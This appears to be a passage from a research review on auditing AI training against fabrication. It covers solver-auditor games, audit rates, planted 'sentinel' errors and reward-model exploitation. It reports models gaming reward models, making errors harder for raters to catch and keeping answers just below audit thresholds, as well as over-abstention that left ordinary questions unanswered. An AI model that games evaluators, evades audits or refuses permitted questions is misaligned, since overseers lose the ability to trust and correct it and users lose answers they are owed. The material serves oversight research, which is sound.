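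Pang and colleagues then tested whether people could spot the errors that remained. They asked three versions of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, to describe the same images, using a prompt that encouraged bold guesses about unclear details. They picked 100 sentences containing a hallucination from each version's descriptions and mixed in a few correct ones. Ten participants judged the sentences without knowing which version had written them.

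| Version | Accuracy on elusive questions | Hallucinations detected | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 s |
| Trained on correctness only | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.2 s |
| Trained with DAPO-V | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.8 s |

Training on correctness alone made the model more accurate, but participants caught fewer of its remaining errors and took longer to judge them. DAPO-V reversed both effects. The researchers used only 100 sentences per version, so the ten-point fall after correctness-only training may partly reflect which sentences they happened to pick. The 17-point difference between the two trained versions is harder to explain that way. The time saved was small, just over a second per judgement, but would add up over many ratings.

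The number of undetected errors can fall even when people detect a smaller share of errors. The model's error rate on the dataset fell from about 39% to 23% after ordinary training. If the detection rates from the image descriptions also held there, undetected errors would have fallen from about 12% of answers to 9%. But a developer who judged the improvement by the drop in reported errors would overestimate it.

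The experiment provides little evidence about abstention, because the grading program marked unnecessary refusals as wrong and the description prompt discouraged models from saying that a detail was unclear. It does show that training can make errors harder for people to catch even when the reward depends on whether answers are correct. No improvement in the raters' honesty or effort would prevent this.

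### A model of what evaluators leave out

Raters who can't verify facts can still judge tone, structure and relevance. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models what happens when an evaluator measures only some of the qualities that matter. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

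Their main result has four assumptions. The quality of an answer has several dimensions, the evaluator measures fewer of them than exist, training does influence the model's behaviour, and the model has a limited amount of effort to divide between them. Wang and Huang also assume that each unit of effort on a dimension brings less improvement than the one before, and that the model behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. If w is a quality's true importance and r its weight in the evaluation, the model's weight is

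λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one

Here λ, which has a different meaning in DAPO-V, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than goals the model has already absorbed, drives behaviour. Unmeasured qualities always receive the lowest weight relative to their importance, so they never receive more effort than under the best allocation, and usually receive less.

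Suppose that clear writing and accurate citations matter equally, that quality grows with the square root of effort, and that raters measure only the writing. With λ at 0.5 and the evaluation's weight on writing equal to its true importance, the model's weights are 1 for writing and 0.5 for citations. The best division of effort is half and half, but the model puts 80% into writing and 20% into citations, which makes the citations 37% worse than they would be under an even split. This contradicts the paper's claim that a measured quality gets too much effort only if the evaluation gives it more weight than it deserves. Here the evaluation weights writing correctly, but writing still gets too much effort because the model gives citations too little weight.

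Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows when a model can use tools. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so do many pairs of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 tools form 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of relevant qualities that the evaluator measures approaches zero. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable systems would put effort into making their output harder to evaluate.

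The theorem follows from its assumptions, but how well it describes fabrication is less certain. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. They acknowledge that an unmeasured quality can benefit when it improves together with a measured one, as accuracy might if raters reward careful reasoning. Effort is an awkward way to describe the choice between inventing a trial and admitting ignorance, since the admission takes less work. Their evaluator either measures a quality or doesn't, while random audits measure accuracy on only some answers. An unannounced audit of one answer in ten gives every answer some expected reward for accuracy. The result is a good reason to expect trouble when nobody checks facts, but it doesn't determine how many checks would be enough.

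### Ways to make checking cheaper

When an answer quotes its sources, the rater doesn't have to search for them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims using only each claim and the passage that had decided its original verdict. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims, which suggests that people judge claims fairly consistently once someone has found the right passage. In *VeriTrail*, too, a preselected set of nine or ten articles was enough for 87% of the claims.

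However, those researchers chose the passages and articles, while a model trained on approval chooses its own quotations. A program can easily confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but not that it represents the source fairly. Wen and colleagues found that their models sometimes supported a wrong answer with genuine fragments of a passage, which made verification harder even for raters who consulted the text. A rater who reads only the quotation would miss anything elsewhere in the source that contradicts it.

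Another option is a critic, a second model that points out possible errors or explains why a claim is true or false. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations from a language model helped people verify claims more efficiently but misled them when the explanations were wrong. The time a critic saves therefore depends on people trusting it, but that trust also leads them to accept its mistakes. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested few such aids on subtle, misleading errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. If the policy and the critic learned the same false statement from similar training text, the critic will probably accept it.

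Automated fact-checking removes most of the human labour. These systems usually split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each and give a verdict. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating false articles with the cost of having an AI agent check them. The cheapest generators produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it cost more than 20 cents. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost on average. Checking a whole article this way is still far cheaper than paying a person $7.50 to check one claim.

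Checking also takes time, which matters when a training run needs a reward for every answer. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, report that methods that check claims one at a time can take more than 100 seconds per answer. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims in an answer at once, using evidence from Google Search, which made the process 6.6 times faster. If a training run samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, checking them all would take about 2,200 machine-hours at 100 seconds per answer, and about 340 at the faster speed.

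Rajendhran and colleagues found that the faster system's scores correlated with the slower system's at 0.94 when comparing whole models, but at 0.80 when comparing individual answers. Reinforcement learning rewards individual answers, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Neither figure measures agreement with the truth, because both compare one automated checker with another. A system that relies on web search also can't settle claims whose evidence is in a private record or behind a paywall.

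For *MUCH*, two OpenAI models labelled the claims in the whole dataset for about $50, or less than half a cent per request. Under the instructions, annotators were to treat a refusal to answer as correct because it introduces no false statement. This rule is sensible for counting hallucinations but risky in a training reward. If the reward were the share of a model's claims labelled correct, the model could get a perfect score by refusing every question.

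Developers can combine machines and people by having a program check everything and sending only the doubtful claims to a person. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a dataset built in this way. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim, and six students reviewed those it had marked false or unverifiable, spending about three hours each. If the program costs m per claim, a person costs h, and the program flags a share u of the claims, the average cost per claim is

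m + u · h

If a program costs 10 cents per claim and flags one claim in five for a person whose review costs $7.50, checking costs an average of $1.60 per claim, almost 80% less than having a person review every claim. The saving comes from claims that the program passes as true and nobody reviews. If the program passes 30% of fabricated claims, the detection rate can't exceed 70%, however careful the human reviewers are. Sending a random 5% of the passed claims to a person as well would add an average of 30 cents per claim and let the developer estimate how many fabrications the program misses.

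## Why an overseer who pays for checks may stop checking

The penalty formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but it depends on how much the overseer chooses to check. If each check costs money and nearly every one confirms that the answer was fine, checking less looks sensible. With few enough checks, fabricating again raises the model's expected reward. Agarwal and colleagues, who applied Becker's rule to AI training, study this problem using a game in which both the overseer and the model respond to rewards.

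### The solver-auditor game

A solver answers a prompt, either honestly or with a fabrication, and an auditor decides whether to audit the answer. In the basic version, an audit always reveals the truth. The solver earns r_M if an audit exposes a fabrication and a higher amount, r_A, otherwise. Fabricating also earns the solver Ω, the extra gain from a persuasive wrong answer, even if the auditor catches it. The auditor loses r_audit for every audit, earns r_catch for each fabrication it exposes, and loses a further r_fp for each audited answer that is honest. If it never audits, its reward is zero.

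Let p_align be the probability that the solver is honest and p_audit the probability of an audit. The expected rewards are

Solver: p_align · I₁ + a constant, where I₁ = p_audit · (r_A − r_M) − Ω

Auditor: p_audit · I₂, where I₂ = r_catch − r_audit − p_align · (r_catch + r_fp)

I₁ is the solver's deterrence margin, the average loss from being caught minus the gain from fabricating. Training favours honesty when I₁ is positive. I₂ is the auditor's audit margin, the average net reward from one audit. The auditor gains r_catch − r_audit per audit if every answer is fabricated, and loses r_audit + r_fp if every answer is honest.

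As long as Ω is positive but smaller than the gap between r_A and r_M, and a catch is worth more than an audit costs, neither player can settle on a single choice. Suppose the solver always fabricates and the auditor never looks. The auditor gains by starting to audit, and when it audits everything, the solver gains by becoming honest. The auditor then gains by stopping, which makes fabrication profitable again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, where both margins are zero:

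p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The solver's honesty has to be at the level where the auditor gains nothing by auditing more or less, so it depends only on the auditor's rewards, not the solver's own. Likewise, the audit rate depends only on the solver's rewards.

### Larger penalties and fewer audits

The table gives an example with r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2, r_fp = 0.5, Ω = 0.5 and a gap of 2 between r_A and r_M. The figures are calculated from the two formulas and are not results from the paper.

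| Change | Honest answers | Answers audited | Unaudited fabrications, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 25% | 35% |
| Reward gap doubled to 4 | 53% | 12.5% | 41% |
| Gain from fabricating halved to 0.25 | 53% | 12.5% | 41% |
| Audit cost cut to 0.05 | 63% | 25% | 28% |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 2 | 72% | 25% | 21% |

Doubling the gap by punishing fabrication more heavily halves auditing and leaves the solver's honesty unchanged, so more fabrications go undetected. Halving Ω by rating abstentions more fairly has the same effect, although it can replace a much larger penalty when the audit rate is fixed. Cheaper audits and better rewards for the auditor do raise honesty.

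Agarwal and colleagues credit this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose work on inspection games around 1990 made it known as the paradox of penalties. They also cite laboratory experiments with people in which higher punishments reduced inspection, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties may therefore deter somewhat better in practice than the table suggests.

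The paradox weakens in an extended version of the game, where verdicts can be wrong and a solver trying to be truthful sometimes states something false. The auditor earns the catch reward for every negative verdict, so it may have reason to keep auditing a fully honest solver. With the costs in the example and a catch reward of 5, auditing everything is worthwhile if more than about 13% of verdicts on such a solver are negative. The equilibrium is then full honesty with full auditing, which is still expensive.

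Training is also not guaranteed to reach a mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues find that such an equilibrium is not in general a stable attractor, meaning that players who start near it need not move towards it. Earlier research on learning in games found that common learning rules can cycle instead. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adapt the rewards during training. Because models change gradually, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold the pair close to a state with an honest solver and few audits, even though that state is not an equilibrium.

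### An experiment with adaptive rewards

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems. The solver, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 7B, wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor, which started from the same model, read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. They trained the two models in turn with GRPO over 80 rounds.

Before each round, a controller picked one of eight reward profiles. One profile, for example, gave a larger reward for abstaining, and another penalised missed bugs more heavily. The controller used Thompson sampling, which favours options with a good record but keeps trying those whose value is still uncertain. It scored each profile on held-out problems, where a correct program counted as 1, a caught bug as 0.5, an abstention as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and an undetected bug as −1.

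The adaptively trained solver's incorrect attempts fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6%. The rate ended between 59.8% and 62.2% under three comparison methods: keeping the default reward profile throughout, using fixed rewards of 1 and 0 for both models, and training the solver without an auditor. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the adaptively trained solver made incorrect attempts on 56.75%, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed 1-or-0 rewards.

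Partway through training under the default profile, the auditor declined to flag 99.7% of the programs it saw. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming common, as in their game. But about 60% of samples on held-out problems were still incorrect at the end of that run, so a shortage of errors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The auditor received no penalty for failing to flag a program, even one with a bug, but it received a penalty of 2 for a badly formed test and 1 for a false alarm. An auditor that is poor at writing tests would therefore have reason not to flag programs, however many bugs there were.

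Under the default profile, the solver earned 0.1 for either an undetected wrong program or an abstention, so it gained nothing by abstaining when the auditor was silent. Under the fixed 1-or-0 rewards, the auditor stayed active, but the solver earned 0 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program whether or not the auditor caught it, so auditing added no penalty.

Most of the improvement came with many more abstentions. The trained solver tended to decline problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every problem. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 99% and 85%. The solver also had the highest success rate on the problems it chose to attempt. But it abstained so often on LiveCodeBench that it solved fewer problems there than the solver trained on fixed 1-or-0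 rewards, and its results were worse than the untrained model's by the researchers' own scoring.

The experiment used one training run per method, so chance may account for part of the difference. It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered, because it used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. The comparison did not include a random rotation through the same profiles, which might have done as well. Executable tests established whether every program was correct, so the run doesn't show what happens when the overseer lacks the resources to check.

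### An overseer who commits in advance

The paradox of penalties depends on the overseer being free to check less often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an overseer who announces an audit policy first and keeps to it. Its example is a government agency that pays benefits based on what applicants report about themselves. Applicants know how often the agency audits each kind of report, and the analysis assumes that when several responses are equally good for them, they choose the one worst for the agency.

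In a small version of the problem, a low report pays 1 and a high report pays 2, and the agency takes 4 from anyone it catches in a false high report. If it audits a share p of high reports, lying yields 2 − 4p on average and honesty yields 1, so lying is worse than honesty once p exceeds a quarter. If the penalty were 8, an eighth would be enough. Das and colleagues prove that, in their model, raising the penalty or lowering the cost of an audit can never leave the agency worse off. When the penalty rises, the agency can reduce its audit rate in proportion and spend less on auditing without changing how applicants behave.

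The same reasoning applies to the solver-auditor game. With the starting numbers in the table, if the auditor commits to checking 26% of answers, honesty is always the solver's better choice, so the solver should answer honestly every time instead of 53% of the time. If the reward gap doubles, checking 13% is enough. But once every answer is honest, the auditor loses 0.7 on each audit, or an average of 0.18 per answer at the 26% rate. It could avoid this loss by stopping its checks, and the solver would take time to become less honest, so the commitment is needed to keep the auditor checking.

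Which assumption fits a laboratory depends on who decides whether an audit takes place. A developer can come close to commitment by writing the audit rate into the training code, so that a random draw selects the answers to audit and nobody reconsiders the rate partway through. But the developer has to carry out the audits during training, because a language model doesn't respond to an announcement. Cutting back on audits after training doesn't change the model until the next round of training.

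A fixed labelling budget is a weaker form of commitment. If the money can only be spent on audits, skipping one saves nothing, so there is little temptation to stop. But the same annotators could usually spend those hours comparing answers for helpfulness, so each audit still takes time from that work. The audit rate can also fall under a fixed budget. If the budget covers 1,000 audits and a training run grows from 10,000 answers to 100,000, the rate drops from 10% to 1% without anyone choosing to check less. The next budget can be renegotiated too, and it is easy to cut if past audits found almost nothing. On balance, commitment describes a single training run reasonably well, but the game without commitment better describes how a laboratory spends from one run to the next.

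An overseer who can't commit to checking may be able to hire someone who will. Agarwal and colleagues cite economic research in which delegating inspection to a separately rewarded supervisor restores commitment, though the supervisor and the inspected party may collude. They also propose, but did not test, a procedure for supervising the auditor itself. A judge, such as a person or a more expensive process, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it passes. Neither the auditor nor the answering model can predict which passed answers the judge will review, and a fabrication found among them can count against both. This guarantees that errors are sometimes found, but deterrence also requires a large enough penalty and a judge that penalises wrong answers sufficiently more often than right ones.

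Repeat business can have a similar effect. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models firms that buy answers from language models, verify them to some degree and resell them. A firm that places no value on future dealings does no checking. If it does value them, the prospect of losing a customer after a hallucination can sustain some checking, and more when a false answer would badly hurt a larger share of users. A labelling contractor hoping for a renewed contract is in a comparable position. The threat of losing a customer works only if the customer eventually discovers the errors. That is an assumption of the model, and it is doubtful for the fabrications that are hardest to verify.

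### People who check a reliable model

Even with a fixed audit rate, the detection rate is uncertain when people do the auditing, because a contract can specify how many answers an annotator opens but not how carefully they read them. As a model improves, careful reading finds fewer fabricated answers, so annotators may have less reason to do it.

Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* predicts that people put in less effort as the AI they work with becomes more accurate. Dell'Acqua also had 181 professional recruiters judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability in an experiment. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters given a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those given a low-quality one or none. The recruiters worked with older systems and on a different task, so the result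 supports the direction of the effect but not its size for fact-checkers today.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As a result, an organisation may reasonably rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

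Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. A worker reviews the output of an AI that is wrong with probability m, and chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 that the employer can't observe. Effort costs the worker c(e) and catches an existing error with probability d(e). If the employer pays R for each correct final answer, the worker increases effort until

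R · m · d′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the extra pay that a little more effort brings, and the right side is the cost of that effort. Effort raises pay only when the AI has made an error, so this extra pay shrinks in proportion to m. Suppose that d(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. A worker then chooses e = R · m. To have half of the errors caught, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer when the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Maximum effort costs the worker only 0.5.

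Random spot checks don't avoid this. If the employer pays only for answers it has checked and found correct, it must pay more for each to make up for the unchecked ones. Yin and colleagues show that more complicated rules, including bonuses for overall accuracy and payments for agreeing with other workers, also require pay to grow without limit as the error rate m approaches zero. Their bound for these rules is much weaker, though. For a worker indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/m, which only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

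Both results assume that pay can't be negative. With the same cost function, an employer that could fine workers would have to charge 500 for each missed error when the AI errs 0.1% of the time, but the fines would average only 0.25 per answer. Few annotators would accept such a contract, so the assumption is realistic, but it means the high cost comes from both the rarity of errors and the limits on fining workers.

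As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer replaces the AI's output with a known mistake in a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays the worker a bonus b for each one corrected. In the example, the worker's effort becomes ρ · b, which doesn't depend on how often the AI errs, so the worker still has a reason to check as the model improves. If 5% of answers contain a planted error, a bonus of 10 keeps the worker catching half of all errors, and the employer pays an average of 0.25 per answer in bonuses.

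Planted errors work only if workers can't tell them from natural ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. An auditor looking for fabrications could use questions about nonexistent papers and court cases, like Naboulsi's. But annotators who saw only planted fabrications of this kind might become good at spotting invented citations and overlook other errors.

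Bonuses can restore checkers' effort but may not restore their skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system erodes the abilities that oversight requires, so people are least prepared for the rare failures, when those abilities matter most. A fact-checker who has approved thousands of sound summaries may no longer know where to look for errors. Planted fabrications would at least reveal the problem, because the share that checkers catch directly estimates their detection rate.

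## How often answers must be audited

Even careful audits change what a model learns only if they are frequent enough. When an audit result is used in training as a number, the developer can make up for rare audits with a larger penalty. But most human feedback consists of comparisons, where an audit can only change which of two answers wins.

### The critical share for comparisons

The derivation in this subsection is original to this report. Suppose raters compare an invented summary of the missing trial with an honest admission that it can't be found. Raters who don't check prefer the fabrication with probability u, and raters who do check prefer the abstention with probability v. If raters check a share q of these comparisons, the abstention wins with probability

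q · v + (1 − q) · (1 − u)

The reward model learns from all the labels together, so it gives the abstention a higher reward only if this probability is above one half. That requires

q > (u − 1/2) / (u + v − 1)

With u = 0.7 and v = 0.9, raters have to check more than a third of the comparisons. The table gives the critical share for other values.

| Unchecked raters who prefer the fabrication | Checkers right 70% of the time | Checkers right 90% of the time | Checkers always right |
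|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| 60% | 33% | 20% | 17% |
| 70% | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| 80% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| 90% | 67% | 50% | 44% |

Even a few audits are enough if the unchecked raters are evenly split, but no number is enough if the checkers do no better than a coin toss. The values of u and v are illustrative. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on heuristics or superficial features. That is a reason to expect u to be above one half, but it doesn't indicate how far above.

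Small changes in the audit rate have large effects near the critical share. In the example, raters prefer the abstention in 48% of comparisons when they check 30% of them, and in 54% when they check 40%. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal optimum multiplies the starting odds of fabricating rather than abstaining by about 55 in the first case and divides them by about 3,000 in the second. Real training is less sensitive, but a developer who audits 10% of comparisons shouldn't expect a third of the benefit of auditing 30%, because training still favours fabrication at both rates.

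Because a comparison records a direction but not a severity, Bentham's remedy of a larger penalty for rarely detected offences isn't available here. The developer can instead give checked comparisons more weight in fitting the reward model. If each counts w times, their effective share is

w · q / (w · q + 1 − q)

At an audit rate of 10%, a weight of 5 gives an effective share of 36%, just above the critical share of one third. The weight must be at least 4.5 at that rate and at least 49.5 at an audit rate of 1%.

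Weighting makes the data less informative because the result depends more heavily on a few labels. By the usual formula for weighted samples, a weight of 5 at an audit rate of 10% leaves the data about as informative as an unweighted set 58% of its size. With a weight of 50 at an audit rate of 1%, that figure falls below 9%, and any mistake by a checker counts 50 times.

Another option is to collect fewer uninformed votes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends letting annotators answer "unsure" or "cannot judge". In the example, if raters chose one of these answers for 78% of the unchecked comparisons and still preferred the fabrication in 70% of the rest, checking 10% of all comparisons would be enough without any weighting.

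Graded ratings can show how bad an answer is. The annotation instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) put confident but entirely wrong answers at the bottom of an honesty scale and "I don't know" higher, level with confident answers that contain minor errors. This helps only if the developer trains on the scores themselves, because converting them into pairs preserves only which answer scored higher.

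The critical share is also valid only if the reward model can't distinguish the comparisons that raters checked from the rest. If every audit concerns medicine, the reward model can learn to score abstentions higher in medicine and fabrications higher everywhere else. The audited comparisons therefore need to cover the same range of questions as the unaudited ones.

### What policies learn when nobody checks facts

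In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy learns from reward models without factual checks and how audits change the result. In economics, rent-seeking means gaining income without creating anything of value. They use the term for a policy that earns reward without giving better answers.

The policies had between one and two billion parameters and came from the Qwen and Llama model families. The researchers trained a reward model from each family on the same comparisons and matched the two for accuracy. Two larger reward models, with eight billion parameters each, supplied the score that the researchers treated as true quality. These models also labelled the comparisons, so no human raters took part. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 600 steps, with 512 answers per step.

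An answer's rent is its score from the small reward model minus its reference score, both in standard deviations. During training, the small reward model's scores kept rising while the reference scores levelled off. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in the reference score.

The researchers looked for the source of this excess by removing one feature at a time from the answers and rescoring them. When the policy and reward model were both Qwen models, formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for 35% of the excess. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of external resources for about 5%. Policies learned whatever their own reward model scored highly, and no single feature accounted for most of the excess.

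The researchers then asked the policies about roughly 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, as Naboulsi did with citations. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. Another language model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

| Policy | Fabricated details about nonexistent items | Left ordinary questions unanswered | Answered ordinary questions correctly |
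|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither reward model verified anything, but they rewarded different styles. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty on the two policies' answers. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Policies trained on it stopped answering and typically explained how to look the answer up.

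Training with the Llama reward model therefore reduced fabrication without any audits, but it also led the policies to avoid ordinary questions. The Llama policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. A developer who measured only fabrication would miss this and count the training as a success. The reward model's initial preferences don't fully explain the drop in fabrication, because it scored fabrications in the Llama policy's early answers about half a standard deviation above honest uncertainty. Deflecting with advice on where to look may have scored higher than either.

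The same study found that a reward model can fail to penalize an error without encouraging it. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion received about the same reward as answers that didn't, although their reference scores were much lower. Training left the frequency of this error roughly unchanged. In the comparison notation, u was close to one half for agreeing with the user, but above one half for inventing details under the Qwen reward model.

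The Qwen reward model preferred fabrications even though the reference models that labelled all its comparisons scored them 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations below honest uncertainty. Wang and colleagues note that prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset they used, rarely contain questions without an answer, so the reward model probably saw few cases in which admitting ignorance was the preferred answer. If so, the problem resembles InstructGPT's trouble with false premises, and a high audit rate doesn't help much when the audited prompts seldom elicit fabrication.

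More training data made the reward models harder to exploit. In a separate test that picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the share of the reward-score gain not matched by the reference score fell from 42% to 17% when the researchers increased the training set from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000. Whether the policy and reward model came from the same family mattered much less. Reward models scored their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but training didn't widen this advantage. The reference models labeled every added comparison, so the benefit of extra data may not carry over to labels from hurried human raters.

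### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

For the audit experiment, Wang and colleagues used the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. Each answer had a fixed chance of an audit. An unaudited answer kept its score from the reward model, while an audited one received

reference score − F · max(0, ρ − τ)

where ρ is the answer's rent and τ is a tolerance that about 10% of the starting policy's answers exceeded. F is the fine per unit of excess rent here, not a flat penalty. The researchers audited 2%, 5% or 20% of answers and set F to 50, 20 or 5, so that the audit rate times F was always 1. Becker's model predicts that the three combinations deter equally well.

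Audits put the reference score into training, so it was no longer an independent measure. The main result was therefore how often two other language models chose the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's.

| Audits | F | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% of answers, at random | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% of answers, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
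| 5% of answers, at random, no fine | 0 | 68.0% |
| Every answer, no fine | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). Severe penalties on 2% of answers worked almost no better than having no audits. Two common remedies that don't use audits lowered the win rate, to 60.4% for penalizing length and 61.4% for combining two reward models.

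The relationship is less regular than the fitted slope suggests. Almost all of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and raising the rate from 5% to 20% added only half a point. The three runs at 5% also varied more than those at the other rates, so it is hard to say where the benefit levels off.

More audits make punishment more certain, but they also mean that more answers receive the reference score instead of the flawed one, which could improve the policy without any deterrence. The researchers tested this by auditing 5% of answers without fines, which raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with fines. Fines therefore seem to account for most of the benefit at 5%. The researchers ran no similar control at 20%, where the total gain was 4.8 points. The reference score could account for much more of that gain, since four times as many answers received it.

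Wang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of frequent audits to lower variance in the training signal. Auditing 2% of the 512 answers in each step means about ten audits and, at the start of training, about one fine. Auditing 20% means about 100 audits and ten fines. The learning algorithm scores each answer against the average of the other seven answers to the same prompt. The lowest score was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined answers dominated the updates.

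A large fine on one answer also unintentionally rewards the other answers in its group. The scores in each group of eight add up to zero, so when one answer scores −28.7, the other seven average +4.1. Some of those seven may be just as bad but not have been audited. These errors cancel over many updates, but a training run with rare audits may not be long enough for that. Group-normalised training would limit such extreme scores, but it would also discard the size of the fine.

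With the rare audits, the share of the reward gain that had no matching rise in the reference score fell from 41% to 20%. The policy did learn to avoid some of what the fines targeted, but it didn't learn to write answers that the judges preferred.

The audit result covers only judged quality, because Wang and colleagues put the questions about nonexistent items to the two starting policies and the 12 policies trained without audits, but not to the audited policies. Audits would probably have penalised fabrications, given how the reference models scored them. But the training prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist, so there may have been few such fabrications to catch. Repeating the questions on the audited policies would take little work and would help show whether frequent audits reduce fabrication too.

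### Random and targeted audits

An overseer who can audit only a few answers may prefer to audit the most suspicious ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing an answer whenever the Qwen reward model scored it higher than the Llama reward model did by more than a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold so that 5% of the starting policy's answers would be audited, and set F to 20.

Targeted audits raised the win rate to 73.1%, the highest of any partial audit. But disagreement between the two reward models grew as the policy changed, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Targeting added 0.26 points to the win rate per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random audits at a 5% rate. The researchers conclude that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones, and that the number of audits is easier to predict.

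That conclusion depends on the random audit rate used for comparison. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% required about 46,000 more audits and increased the win rate by 0.5 points. The targeted method required about 10,000 more audits than random auditing at 5%, and its win rate was 2.2 points higher. Targeting may therefore be the better use of additional money, although the difference between the two methods at the intended 5% budget was within the margin of error.

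A policy could also learn to avoid audits by keeping its answers just below a fixed threshold. When tax authorities inspect firms above a certain size more strictly, some firms report a size just below it, which economists call bunching. The researchers looked for the same pattern in training. Under targeted audits, there were 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict. Under random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The interval for the difference includes zero. The audit rate rose, so the policy clearly did not evade audits on a large scale. Random audits also become ineffective if a model can predict which answers an overseer will check.

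### Auditing a quarter of the answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers can't, in general, avoid audits by monitoring the training run when training uses an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. The checker returns the same rewards whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so the training records are identical in both cases. No monitor that uses only those records can tell the cases apart, or guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The developer needs other information, such as audits or knowledge of the task that rules out one of the cases.

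The test of how many audits are enough used a deliberately simple task. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a set of rules. An automatic checker looked only at the last pair. Each prompt included a hint in which that pair was right but some of the earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%.

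In other runs, Moya and colleagues audited each accepted answer with a fixed probability and used the errors they found to correct the update. Accuracy was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, 93.9% when they audited half and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The variation between runs was large enough to explain these differences. Auditing a quarter required an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

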